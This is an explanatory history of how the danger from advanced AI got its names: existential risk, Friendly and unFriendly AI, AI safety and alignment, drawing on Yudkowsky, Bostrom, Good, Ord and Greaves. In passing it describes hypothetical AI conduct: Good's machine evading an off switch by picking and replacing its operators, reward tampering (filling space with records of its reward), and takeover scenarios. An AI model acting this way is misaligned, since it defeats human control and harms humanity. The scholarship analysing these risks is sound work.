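# Existential risk, friendly AI and unfriendly AI: how the danger from advanced AI got its names

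## Where the names came from

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could harm humanity beyond recovery, or even kill everyone. They have never settled on one name for the subject. "Existential risk" is a common choice, but it also covers asteroids and engineered plagues. Some writers favored "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" in the 2000s. "AI safety" and "AI alignment" refer to research on preventing the harm. These terms are often used interchangeably, but they have different meanings, and the people who chose them had reasons for their choices. Two of the names appeared in print or online in 2001, both accompanied by the same story.

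In the story, someone asks a very capable AI to solve a mathematical problem. More computing power would help, so the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computers. This kills everyone, including the person who asked, even though the AI isn't hostile to anyone.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky told the story about the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. He used it first to answer an imaginary sceptic, who offered the dead solar system as an objection to a short definition of "friendly". Yudkowsky replied that the example works only because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, already knows that this is "unfriendly behavior". He wanted a machine to understand whatever people use to make that judgement.

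Later in the same document he named the story the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" and analysed it as an engineering fault. In his terms, a supergoal is something an AI pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it pursues as a means. He saw two ways for a subgoal to undermine a supergoal. The first was that the AI might not look far enough ahead to notice that dismantling the planets would hurt people. This did not worry him much, because an AI clever enough to convert the solar system should be clever enough to notice, and programmers would see plenty of small mistakes of the same type in the laboratory first. The second, which he thought would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", was that the builders might make the proof itself the supergoal and leave out everything that made a person want a proof, such as having someone alive to read it.

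The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) told nearly the same story in *Existential Risks*, under the heading "Badly programmed superintelligence". In his version, which uses Yudkowsky's vocabulary, we mistakenly promote a subgoal to a supergoal. We ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into calculating equipment. For further analysis he cited Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI 0.9" (his reference 35), a draft that had begun to circulate among transhumanists on 18 April 2001. In his chapter on policy, Yudkowsky in turn called AI an existential risk, credited Bostrom with the term and quoted his definition. He was presumably working from the 2001 draft of Bostrom's paper, which wasn't published in a journal until 2002. Neither man seems to have invented the story, since Yudkowsky recalled hearing a version of it from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders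 of AI research.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky agreed on the facts but classified the case differently, Bostrom as a kind of disaster and Yudkowsky as a kind of design fault, and each man's label suits his classification. Bostrom put it fourth in a list of eleven ways for intelligent life on Earth to end suddenly, in rough order of probability, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. Yudkowsky put it among the ways in which an AI's goals can go wrong, alongside machines that learn to tamper with their own measure of success.

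The rest of this report often uses two more terms. A superintelligence is a mind much better than the best human minds in practically every field. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the more modest idea of a machine that can handle about the same range of intellectual tasks as a person.

### What people called it before 2001

The worry is far older than either name. On 13 June 1863 the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter "Darwin Among the Machines". The date comes from a note in his *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*. Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, signed the letter "Cellarius". In the text, which is also in his *Canterbury Pieces*, he treats machines as a new kingdom of life evolving much faster than plants or animals. He wrote that people are building "our own successors" and will become "the inferior race".

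He expected humanity to survive, because machines would need people to feed and repair them. Machines would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, probably in greater comfort than people had in his day. He still called for "war to the death" against every machine. Two years later, in the same newspaper, he argued the reverse, that machines are extra limbs for human beings and that it is a mistake to expect them to triumph. It is hard to know how seriously he meant any of it.

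In 1951, Alan Turing was at least uneasy about thinking machines, and he called the problem "this new danger". In a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, they should feel humbled as a species.

The statistician I. J. Good named the "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain to its makers how to control it. The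 danger is that the machine might not meet this condition, and Good did not give that danger a name.

He was blunter elsewhere. A timeline in lukeprog's series *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying in 1959 that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This anticipated most of the idea of Friendly AI by four decades. In 1970 Good explained why an off switch might not help. The machine could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid, choose older men who had no fear of losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the problem and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

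By the 1990s the fashionable word was "Singularity". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The paper predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and used "Singularity" for the point after which existing models of the world stop working. Vinge complained that Good had described the runaway without following up its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that the "physical extinction of the human race is one possibility", and perhaps not the scariest one. He also imagined minds of human ability serving as specialised parts of larger ones.

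By 2000 there were words for the machine, the runaway process and the moment when prediction fails, but none of these words referred to harm. "Singularity" was especially awkward because it suited optimists just as well. Burden (2023) relates in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that the futurist Ray Kurzweil used the same idea to describe something he looked forward to, and later predicted it for 2045.

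Popular culture pictured the harm as robot armies. Bostrom's references include a 2000 conference paper titled "How to Avoid a Robot Takeover". In a note, he wrote that robots of roughly human ability were extremely unlikely to exterminate humanity in a conventional war, although the idea was common in the mass media. Yudkowsky complained at length about stories in which AIs behave like resentful people. Each needed a term that would not remind readers of the *Terminator* films.

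### The circle around 2000

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both moved among transhumanists, people who hope that technology will let human beings outgrow their present bodies, lifespans and intelligence. Transhumanists held much of their discussion on the extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. According to lukeprog, the list hosted hundreds of discussions of ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Its early subscribers agreed to keep their messages private, so it is difficult to work out who first said what, and any claim that one of the two men had an idea before the other deserves some caution.

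The two also shared an audience at the Foresight Institute, which studied nanotechnology. Bostrom tried out the term "existential risk" there. In the website announcement *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he described his draft as an expanded version of a talk at a recent Foresight gathering, introduced the threats as "what I call 'existential risks'", and wondered whether the text might become a white paper for the institute. Foresight's chairman, K. Eric Drexler, supplied a sentence of praise for the front of Yudkowsky's document. Bostrom's reference list gives a fair picture of the circle, with Drexler's books, the economist Robin Hanson's articles in the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*, and a *Transhumanist FAQ* that Bostrom had helped to write.

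This setting explains some oddities in the names. AI was one of many dangers, and most people thought first of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky called nanotechnology the "deadline" for AI, because he thought a Friendly AI would help the world survive nanotechnology far more than success with nanotechnology would help anyone build a Friendly AI. The circle was also extremely hopeful. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as its extinction, and he thought that potential included a "posthuman" civilisation of technologically enhanced beings. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" as a name for something he wanted to build, and he described the good outcome as "apotheosis", with endless growth for every human being.

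Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Burden writes that its original mission was to create safe advanced AI. The institute later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to the safety problems such a system would raise, though Burden could not establish when. In 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study threats from advanced AI along with other large questions about humanity's prospects.

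### An outcome, a machine or a field

In the solar system story, "existential risk" refers to the ending, in which intelligent life on Earth is gone for good. The term would fit equally well if a comet had caused it. "Unfriendly AI" refers to the machine, whose goals make it dangerous to people, however much or little it destroys. Yudkowsky's glossary gives the examples of an AI of about human ability that starts shooting people and a far more capable one that exterminates humanity and takes us apart for our atoms. An AI that shoots a few people before somebody unplugs it is unfriendly, but the shooting is nothing like an existential catastrophe. The solar system story fits both terms, which is why it could appear in both texts.

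"AI safety" and "AI alignment" are names for work that a foundation can fund and a student can take a degree in. Burden calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The term "alignment" therefore covers research on AI that could dismantle planets as well as research on chatbots that flatter their users.

Some of these names don't fit neatly into one category. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" both for machines that behave well and for the study of how to build them. "AI existential safety", the term Burden prefers, names a field by the outcome its members want to prevent, which is harm from AI that matters morally at least as much as human extinction.

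No two of the labels mean the same thing, but they compete for the same attention, because a conference, a charity or a bill in parliament gets one title, and newcomers take their first idea of the problem from it. People may also accept one label and reject another without contradicting themselves. A reader whom Bostrom convinced in 2002 might sensibly have gone to work on nanotechnology, which ranked above AI on his list of risks. An engineer can work on AI safety for thirty years and regard all talk of extinction as nonsense.

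### The labels by date

Each entry gives a prominent use of the label, which is not always the earliest.

- 2001: "Friendly AI" and "unFriendly AI". Yudkowsky's draft circulates from 18 April, and version 1.0 follows on 15 June.
- 2001–2002: "existential risk". Bostrom circulates his paper in 2001 and publishes it in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2002.
- Between 2005 and 2012: "long-term catastrophic risks". The Singularity Institute uses neither of the 2001 labels in the title of a paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.
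- 2012: "AI risk", in the title of lukeprog's series.
- 2014: "superintelligence", from Bostrom's book of that name. In the same year MIRI calls its research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, an early step towards "AI alignment".
- 2016: "AI safety", in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues.
- 2023: "AI existential safety", in Burden's history of the field. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement on "the risk of extinction from AI", and the British government sets up an AI Safety Institute.
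- 2025: "AI security". The British government changes its institute's name to the AI Security Institute.
- 2026: "existential risk", "AI safety" and "AI alignment" are all in current use, and "unfriendly AI" is rare outside histories of the subject.

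## The case for "existential risk"

Bostrom arrived at "existential risk" by classifying risks in a 2002 paper. He described a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. He then set probability aside, divided scope into personal, local and global and intensity into endurable and terminal, and put examples in the resulting grid.

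| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom uses "terminal" to cover more than death. A personal outcome is terminal if it kills someone or cripples them so permanently that they can never live anything like the life they hoped for. Life imprisonment and severe permanent brain damage both qualify. At the local level, he counts permanent enslavement alongside genocide. The same applies at the global level, so humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe and still have billions of living members. He defines a risk as existential if an adverse outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

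An event can be horrible without being an existential risk. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years as endurable, because humanity as a whole could eventually recover from it, even if many individuals and persecuted groups could not. He also classed a small nuclear war between India and Pakistan as endurable. But he counted the first detonation of an atomic bomb as an existential risk, because some people at the time feared it might ignite the atmosphere and didn't yet know that this was physically impossible. Risk in his sense depends on what people know when they act. By that reasoning, AI can be an existential risk today even if it turns out to have been harmless all along.

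### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. He took the names partly from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends with a whimper instead of a bang, and partly from the title of a book on relativity by the philosopher John Earman. AI appears in all four classes, though in one only in a footnote.

A bang is sudden extinction, by accident or on purpose. The AI that turns the solar system into a computer belongs here.

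In a crunch, human life continues but humanity never reaches the posthuman stage that Bostrom hoped for. A collapsed civilisation might fail to rebuild because earlier generations had burned all the easily extracted coal and oil, or a world government might stop technological development. In the footnote, Bostrom considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, but he doubts that this would be a crunch. (He writes "whimper", but the note is attached to his list of crunches, so this looks like a slip.) The machine would have to be too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself, because otherwise the outcome would be a shriek.

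A shriek is a future in which some form of posthumanity arrives but covers only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. One route starts with an upload, a human mind copied from a brain into a computer. The upload goes through the kind of intelligence explosion that Good imagined and gets so far ahead of everyone else that it can stop them from following and arrange the world to suit itself. Bostrom also lists, in a single sentence, a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its faulty goals. In another route, a small group of people controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. The machine does exactly what the group wants, and everyone else has to live in a world built around the group's peculiarities.

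In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually and irreversibly, until the things we value have disappeared or nearly disappeared. In an appendix, Bostrom sketches how AI could cause this. Uploads and machine intelligences can copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves, so they could evolve much faster than people do. Those that spend some of their resources on unproductive activities, which Bostrom calls hobbies, would lose ground to those that spend everything on competing. The winners needn't enjoy anything, and might not even be conscious. A tax on the non-hobbyists would help, but a society that imposed one would lose out to societies that didn't. The only escape might therefore be a singleton, Bostrom's term for one independent agent at the highest level of organisation. His examples are a democratic world government and "a friendly superintelligence",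 for which he cites Yudkowsky, so the founding paper on existential risk includes Friendly AI as a possible way to prevent one.

Later writers have mixed the two vocabularies. *Existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry by Bloom, Pace and colleagues on the Alignment Forum website, restates Bostrom's classes and puts "an unfriendly AI" among the bangs and "a flawed friendly AI" among the shrieks.

Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs. His subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the overall chance of existential disaster below 25%.

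### The 2013 revision, and Ord's version

The grid seemed to class ageing as an existential risk, because ageing kills people everywhere and so appears both global and terminal, even though humanity survives it. According to Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, this problem led Bostrom to add future generations to the grid in 2008.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) expands the classification. Scope now runs from personal through local, global and "trans-generational" to "pan-generational", meaning it affects all or almost all future generations. The paper renames intensity "severity" and gives its levels as imperceptible, endurable and crushing. An existential risk must be at least crushing and pan-generational. Under the revised definition, it threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or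 "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

The definition includes "premature" because everything ends eventually. If our descendants last until the universe runs down and make good use of the time, Bostrom calls that an existential success. "Desirable" adds a value judgement that he had previously made only in his description of shrieks.

He also replaced the names inspired by Eliot with plainer ones. The new names depend on the concept of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable.

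- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches it in good condition and later loses its prospects for good.

Most of the new AI examples fall under flawed realization. Machines might replace biological minds without being conscious, leaving a rich and capable civilisation with no one to enjoy it. Competition among machine intelligences might also gradually undo a good start. Bostrom told his readers not to worry about subsequent ruination for now, because all we can do about it is reach maturity safely.

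In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction. He sorts these catastrophes by the kind of world that gets locked in: one without humans (extinction), one without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or one whose civilisation is intact but has little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, he explains that he singles out humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral arguments, not because only *Homo sapiens* counts. If we create other such beings, he wants "humanity" to include them. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers Ord's definition and Bostrom's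 essentially equivalent, since an extinct humanity has no potential left.

The broad sense is still in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and "permanent human disempowerment", in which people lose any real influence over where civilisation goes and any realistic way of regaining it, though they may remain alive and prosperous. This is closer to what worries many people about AI than Ord's dystopia is, because it could happen without making anyone miserable.

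### What the label has going for it

Neither the grid nor any of these definitions specifies a cause. This is useful for discussing AI, because people who agree that it could end badly often disagree about how. Sienicki and Sienicki list AI systems with the wrong goals, people who use AI to do harm, careless organisations, and companies or states that deploy systems too fast because their rivals might. None of these requires a hostile machine, and one of them may begin with a system that works as intended. Researchers who emphasise different causes can still say they are working on the same problem.

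Writers have also extended the vocabulary to dangers short of a catastrophe. Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, or weakens our ability to respond to one, without being an existential risk itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses this term to bring existing AI systems into the discussion.

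The label also groups AI with nuclear war and engineered plagues. Bostrom argued in 2002 that dangers of this size have enough in common to form a category, whatever their physical causes. Trial and error is useless against them because nobody would get a chance to learn from a failure. Every country benefits if one country reduces them, so each is tempted to leave the expense to others. Future generations have as much at stake as we do. Almost nobody studied these dangers, and Bostrom complained that there was more scholarly work on the life habits of the dung fly. Someone who accepts all this about nuclear weapons has at least a reason to look at AI.

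Comparing AI with other dangers doesn't always make it look worse. In the same paper, Bostrom argued for developing superintelligence early, preferably before advanced nanotechnology, for much the same reason as Yudkowsky. Whether or not they were right, the question is hard to discuss without a term that covers both dangers.

Another argument is the size of the loss. Bostrom's 2013 paper quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the surviving 1% could go on to have a history far longer than ours so far.

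Bostrom estimated the value of reducing existential risk. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there could be 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then have an expected gain of 10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives, which is 100 million. His estimates for a civilisation that spreads through space are far higher.

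The arithmetic works only if the value of lives adds up and a life that might exist in a million years counts as much as one that exists already. Many people reject one or both of these assumptions. Bostrom knew this and pointed to other grounds for concern, such as the philosopher Robert Adams's view that we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. But the priority that existential risk deserves still depends on which moral theory is right, and a reader who rejects the arithmetic may want another reason to care about existential risk as a category.

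The best argument for including outcomes short of extinction comes from a case in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015). A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and watches everyone so closely that rebellion is impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop agriculture for decades and everybody dies. If we define the catastrophe as extinction, we have to blame the volcano. But most of the damage was done when the regime took power, and something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. The term "existential catastrophe" lets us count the takeover as the disaster.

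### Global catastrophic risk

People often confuse existential risk with the related term "global catastrophic risk", which means a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Bostrom used the term himself when he co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, but in 2013 he worried that money for existential risk would shift towards global catastrophes that involved "little or no existential risk".

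Parfit's war, which kills 99% of people, would be by far the worst global catastrophe in history, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors or their descendants never rebuilt civilization. If an AI system brought down power grids on every continent and millions of people died before engineers restored them, that would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

Some existential catastrophes would do little visible harm, so they aren't simply the worst of the global catastrophes. One of Bostrom's forms of permanent stagnation is "plateauing", in which progress levels off for good, perhaps somewhat above where it is today. People in that world might live a little better than we do, and few of them would notice anything wrong, but by his definition they would be living through an existential catastrophe. Anyone who finds that absurd would probably prefer the narrower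 or the more ordinary term.

### Does anyone know what "potential" means?

Greaves surveyed the possible definitions and found that writers don't agree on one and don't always make clear which they are using. Usage is even looser in the AI debate. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that people on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" more or less interchangeably. They suggest keeping "existential" mainly for extinction.

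Most of the trouble comes from the word "potential". Greaves considers three possible meanings, one of which is the value of the best future that is still possible. Hardly anything destroys potential in that sense, because some very unlikely route to the best future nearly always remains. Her example is a worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of eventually being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so no potential has been lost in this sense, even though "existential risk" is meant to cover this sort of event.

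Potential also can't be defined as how well things would go if humanity always acted as wisely as it could. Many of the scenarios are frightening because people won't act wisely, and the definition would rule out that danger from the start.

That leaves expected value, the average value of all the possible futures, with each weighted by its probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed this in 2015. Greaves makes it precise with a comparison. Let C be the event in question, let X be the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and let α be some large fraction. C is an existential catastrophe if

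(expected value now − expected value given C) > α × (expected value now − expected value given X).

The loss from C has to be a large fraction of the loss from extinction. Greaves thinks either 90% or 50% would be a reasonable choice for α.

Some invented numbers show how this applies to the dictatorship. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, the future we can expect today has a value of 100, and a future under the dictatorship has a value of 5. After the takeover there is a 1% chance of getting back to 100 and a 99% chance of staying at 5, so the expected value is 1 + 4.95, or 5.95. The loss is about 94% as large as the loss from extinction, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe at either threshold. If the rebels then win despite the odds, expected value rises sharply again. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the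 sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

Suppose that the dictators use powerful AI to make their rule unbreakable but keep this secret, and the public finds out years later. The public's estimate of how good the future will be collapses on the day of the discovery, even though the catastrophe happened at the takeover and the discovery only revealed it. Greaves therefore wants "given C" to refer to what C would bring about, not what C would merely be evidence for.

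Torres's more basic complaint is that no facts could settle what "potential" means. A transhumanist may think we fulfil our potential by becoming posthuman, an anarcho-primitivist may think we do so by going back to hunting and gathering, and somebody else may want to measure progress by happiness. It is also unclear whether "intelligent life" would have survived if a volcanic winter killed every human but spared the chimpanzees. Torres adds that the definition gives the wrong answer if our destroyers are themselves intelligent, come from Earth and go on to flourish.

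Bostrom concedes part of this in the 2013 paper, where he says that existential risk is partly an evaluative notion and compares it to "democracy". We can tell that a jar of pebbles isn't a democracy without settling political philosophy, even though some countries are hard to classify. Likewise, nearly everyone would agree that humanity had failed if a few people scraped a miserable living in a ruined ecosystem while great technology lay unused.

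Bostrom also argues that if we don't know what the best future would be, we have a strong reason to keep our options open until we are wiser. We can then protect humanity's potential without first agreeing on what it is for. This argument works well against people who are unsure what they want, but much less well against the anarcho-primitivist, who is sure. Bostrom's definition would count a permanent return to the forest as permanent stagnation, however happy everyone was. He could answer that an existential catastrophe doesn't have to be bad, all things considered, since he says explicitly that badness is not part of the definition. That is consistent, but it is awkward to ask people to prevent a catastrophe that might be good.

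Torres's objection to "permanent" is harder to answer. If a disaster cripples civilisation for a billion years and civilisation then recovers, the damage wasn't permanent, so the disaster doesn't count as an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the problem by dropping the word. Greaves restores it to exclude a far-fetched case in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people within one century, after which life returns to normal. She excludes this case because the ones people really worry about all make the whole future worse. This is a sensible way to focus attention, but it seems to leave her definition open to Torres's objection.

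Torres proposes fixing the definition by asking whether the catastrophe would strike our present population "or any future population that we care about". This gives the right answer for both chimpanzees and murderous successors, but it makes the definition depend explicitly on who "we" are.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that the definitions agree most of the time, and the solar system story supports them. But many of the cases in which AI leaves people alive are disputed, such as dictatorships that might fall and prosperous worlds that nobody directs. The meaning of "extinction" can also be unclear. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the possibility that no biological humans remain but computer emulations of humans carry on, and leaves open whether humanity would then be extinct.

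### What people hear

Most people who come across "existential risk" have never seen Bostrom's grid and already know the adjective from elsewhere, many of them from existentialism. *Can a word have an existential crisis?* (Oxford University Press, 2024), by a linguist, collects *New York Times* headlines such as "Iowa Faces an Existential Crisis" and "Baseball's Existential Crisis". These headlines were about identity and purpose, the traditional concerns of an existential crisis, rather than the possibility that Iowa or baseball would cease to exist. The research index Zendy even lists "existentialism" first among the subjects of Bostrom's 2013 paper, which has nothing to do with existentialism.

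Others know the word "existential" from politics. "Existential threat" came into wider use during the Cold War, when people feared Soviet nuclear weapons (Merriam-Webster, 2016). When President Obama said that a group of "vicious killers" posed no existential threat, he meant that they couldn't destroy the United States. Some critics mocked him because the word reminded them of existentialist philosophy. In this usage, the thing under threat can be a country, a religion or an industry. The *Columbia Journalism Review* found a newspaper executive calling it "an existential question" whether Donald Trump would change his style.

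Heavy use has weakened the phrase's meaning. Dot Wordsworth, who writes about language in the *Spectator*, observed that "existential threat" had come to mean little more than "deadly threat". The security scholar Steve Saideman complains that politicians and pundits often stretch it until it means nothing. He thinks climate change might be an existential threat to the Maldives but not to Canada.

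Among specialists, by contrast, the word tends to suggest extinction alone. Greaves has some sympathy with the view that "existential" is a poor name for outcomes in which everybody goes on existing. She offers the reply that a flourishing future ceases to exist in those cases, but she keeps the word mainly because everyone else already uses it.

There is little good evidence of how lay readers understand the phrase. Pollsters tend to avoid the question by asking about extinction. In a survey on existential risks, Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to name three things that might lead to "the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". That wording is clear, but we can't learn from the answers how the same people would have understood "existential".

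The nearest thing to a direct test is a Twitter poll by the environmental magazine Grist. Osaka and Yoder (2020) report in *Climate change is a catastrophe. But is it an 'existential threat'?* that about 240 people said what they thought it meant to call climate change an existential threat. Only about half thought it meant that humans could be wiped out completely. A quarter thought it meant a change in how we live, and a smaller group thought it was a buzzword that showed the speaker was serious. Osaka and Yoder call the poll "wildly unscientific", and it asked about climate change and used "threat" rather than Bostrom's "risk". Still, such a wide split suggests that a speaker can't count on people to understand the term in any one way.

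The confusion has caused at least one public quarrel. When Senator Bernie Sanders called climate change an existential threat in a 2019 debate, the website FactCheck.org corrected him on the grounds that scientists don't expect it to "obliterate all people on the planet". Many people on Twitter found this pedantic. The correction was also incomplete by Bostrom's definition, under which a threat is existential if it could permanently collapse civilisation, even without killing everyone.

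## The case for "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI

"Friendly" is a word even young children know, so it is easier to understand than "existential", which few people can define exactly. In 2001 Yudkowsky gave it a technical sense and a capital letter. Most of the arguments about the word since then come from the difference between his sense and the ordinary one.

### Three senses of "Friendly AI"

In the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky lists three senses of the term.

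- The field of study that tries to produce AI systems whose actions benefit people and don't harm them, once those systems can make plans about the real world.
- An AI that somebody designed to be Friendly. Within the document, this means an AI with the particular architecture he proposed.
- An AI that is Friendly at the moment. His example is that the first AI to go through a "hard takeoff", a jump from human ability or less to far beyond it within days or hours, "had better be a Friendly AI".

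Yudkowsky used the term "failure of Friendliness" for a mistake that leads an otherwise Friendly AI to do something unFriendly, perhaps because of an error in its goals or a false belief about the world. He called the failure "catastrophic" if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, or if the error disables whatever would have corrected it.

Bostrom defines a catastrophe by what happens to humanity, while Yudkowsky defines it by what happens to the AI's goals, regardless of the number of victims. If an AI poisons a city's water because it misread a chemistry table, and then does all it can to make amends, Yudkowsky would count that as an ordinary failure. The failure is catastrophic when an AI stops caring about human welfare, even if it hasn't yet hurt anybody.

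He defined Friendliness intuitively, as whatever conduct and outcomes a human would regard as benevolent, or "nice, rather than malicious". A Friendly AI does what you ask if this hurts nobody else or affects only what is yours. It doesn't hurt, kill or alter people against their will.

The term "Friendly AI" describes how a machine behaves. Yudkowsky wrote that he chose it to avoid implying a particular internal solution, such as copying the instincts that make people befriend each other. A machine could therefore be Friendly without feeling friendship, and research groups with quite different designs could all say they were working on Friendly AI.

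He expected people to disagree about which behaviour qualifies as Friendly. Twenty futurists would give twenty answers, because one pictures a machine that runs a city's traffic and another pictures a superintelligence that manages all the matter in the solar system. But some of the disagreement is about facts. He imagined a planet where driving on the right or the left is a bitter political issue between two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, who both want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side of the road is safer and send the cars there. He admitted he couldn't think of a real controversy as clear-cut as this one.

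For harder questions, he wanted the AI to treat its own goals as guesses about Friendliness. In his design, the programmers' statements are evidence of what Friendliness is, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. An AI that treats its goals as guesses has no reason to resist correction.

The guesses are roughly about what humans have in common. If you combined everyone's preferences, he argued, selfish wishes would largely cancel out because each person favors themselves, while altruistic wishes would reinforce each other like the light in a laser. He also set a minimum standard for a definition of Friendliness. Probably at least 95% of people would agree that killing everyone to solve the Riemann hypothesis is unFriendly, and a definition that couldn't achieve that much agreement wouldn't distinguish a Friendly AI from one that valued cats.

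### What changed in 2004 and 2006

Within three years, Yudkowsky (2004) had a new account. He proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a Friendly AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were the people we wish we were. It would act on these idealised wishes only where they largely agree, and would leave other choices open.

By then he was unhappy with the "AI" half of the label. In a "misleading terminology alert" he suggested that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He also complained that people spent their time arguing about what Friendliness should be because that was the easy part, just as it is easier to explain why you want to fly to London than to explain a Boeing 747.

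He thought the hard part was giving a self-modifying machine any lasting goal that wouldn't automatically wipe out the human species. If you reward an AI whenever a user presses a button, it may fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its own reward. An AI trained to make people smile may fill it with tiny smiley faces.

Yudkowsky (2006) then circulated a draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter that appeared in Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. He announced it as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people who had linked to *Creating Friendly AI* to link to the chapter instead.

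The chapter gives "Friendly AI" two senses, while the glossary gave it three. The term now means either a body of technique or an AI made with that technique that has "specified motivations". An AI that turns out benevolent by luck no longer seems to qualify. This fits Yudkowsky's argument in the chapter. He thought we could survive not knowing how to build a friendly AI, as long as we knew that we didn't know, but he feared researchers who would feel sure their AI was friendly without being able to explain why.

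He also introduced the idea of an optimization process, a system that steers the future towards a small target among a vast number of possibilities. "Friendly" describes the target. If someone drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict each turn, but you can predict that you will end up at the airport. Similarly, we can't foresee each step a superintelligence will take, but we might know where it will end up if its makers have chosen its target well and understand their own design.

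The makers of an AI can fail in two ways. In a technical failure, the AI doesn't work as they expected because they misunderstood their own code. In a philosophical failure, the AI does what they intended, but they intended the wrong thing.

### How "unfriendly" got its meaning

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought the agents in *The Matrix* and Skynet in *Terminator 2* were obviously unFriendly, as were most AIs that kill a human being. He allowed for extenuating circumstances, such as a doctor giving a lethal injection to a dying patient who has asked for it. The agents and Skynet fight people on purpose, so they don't much help a reader imagine a machine that kills out of indifference.

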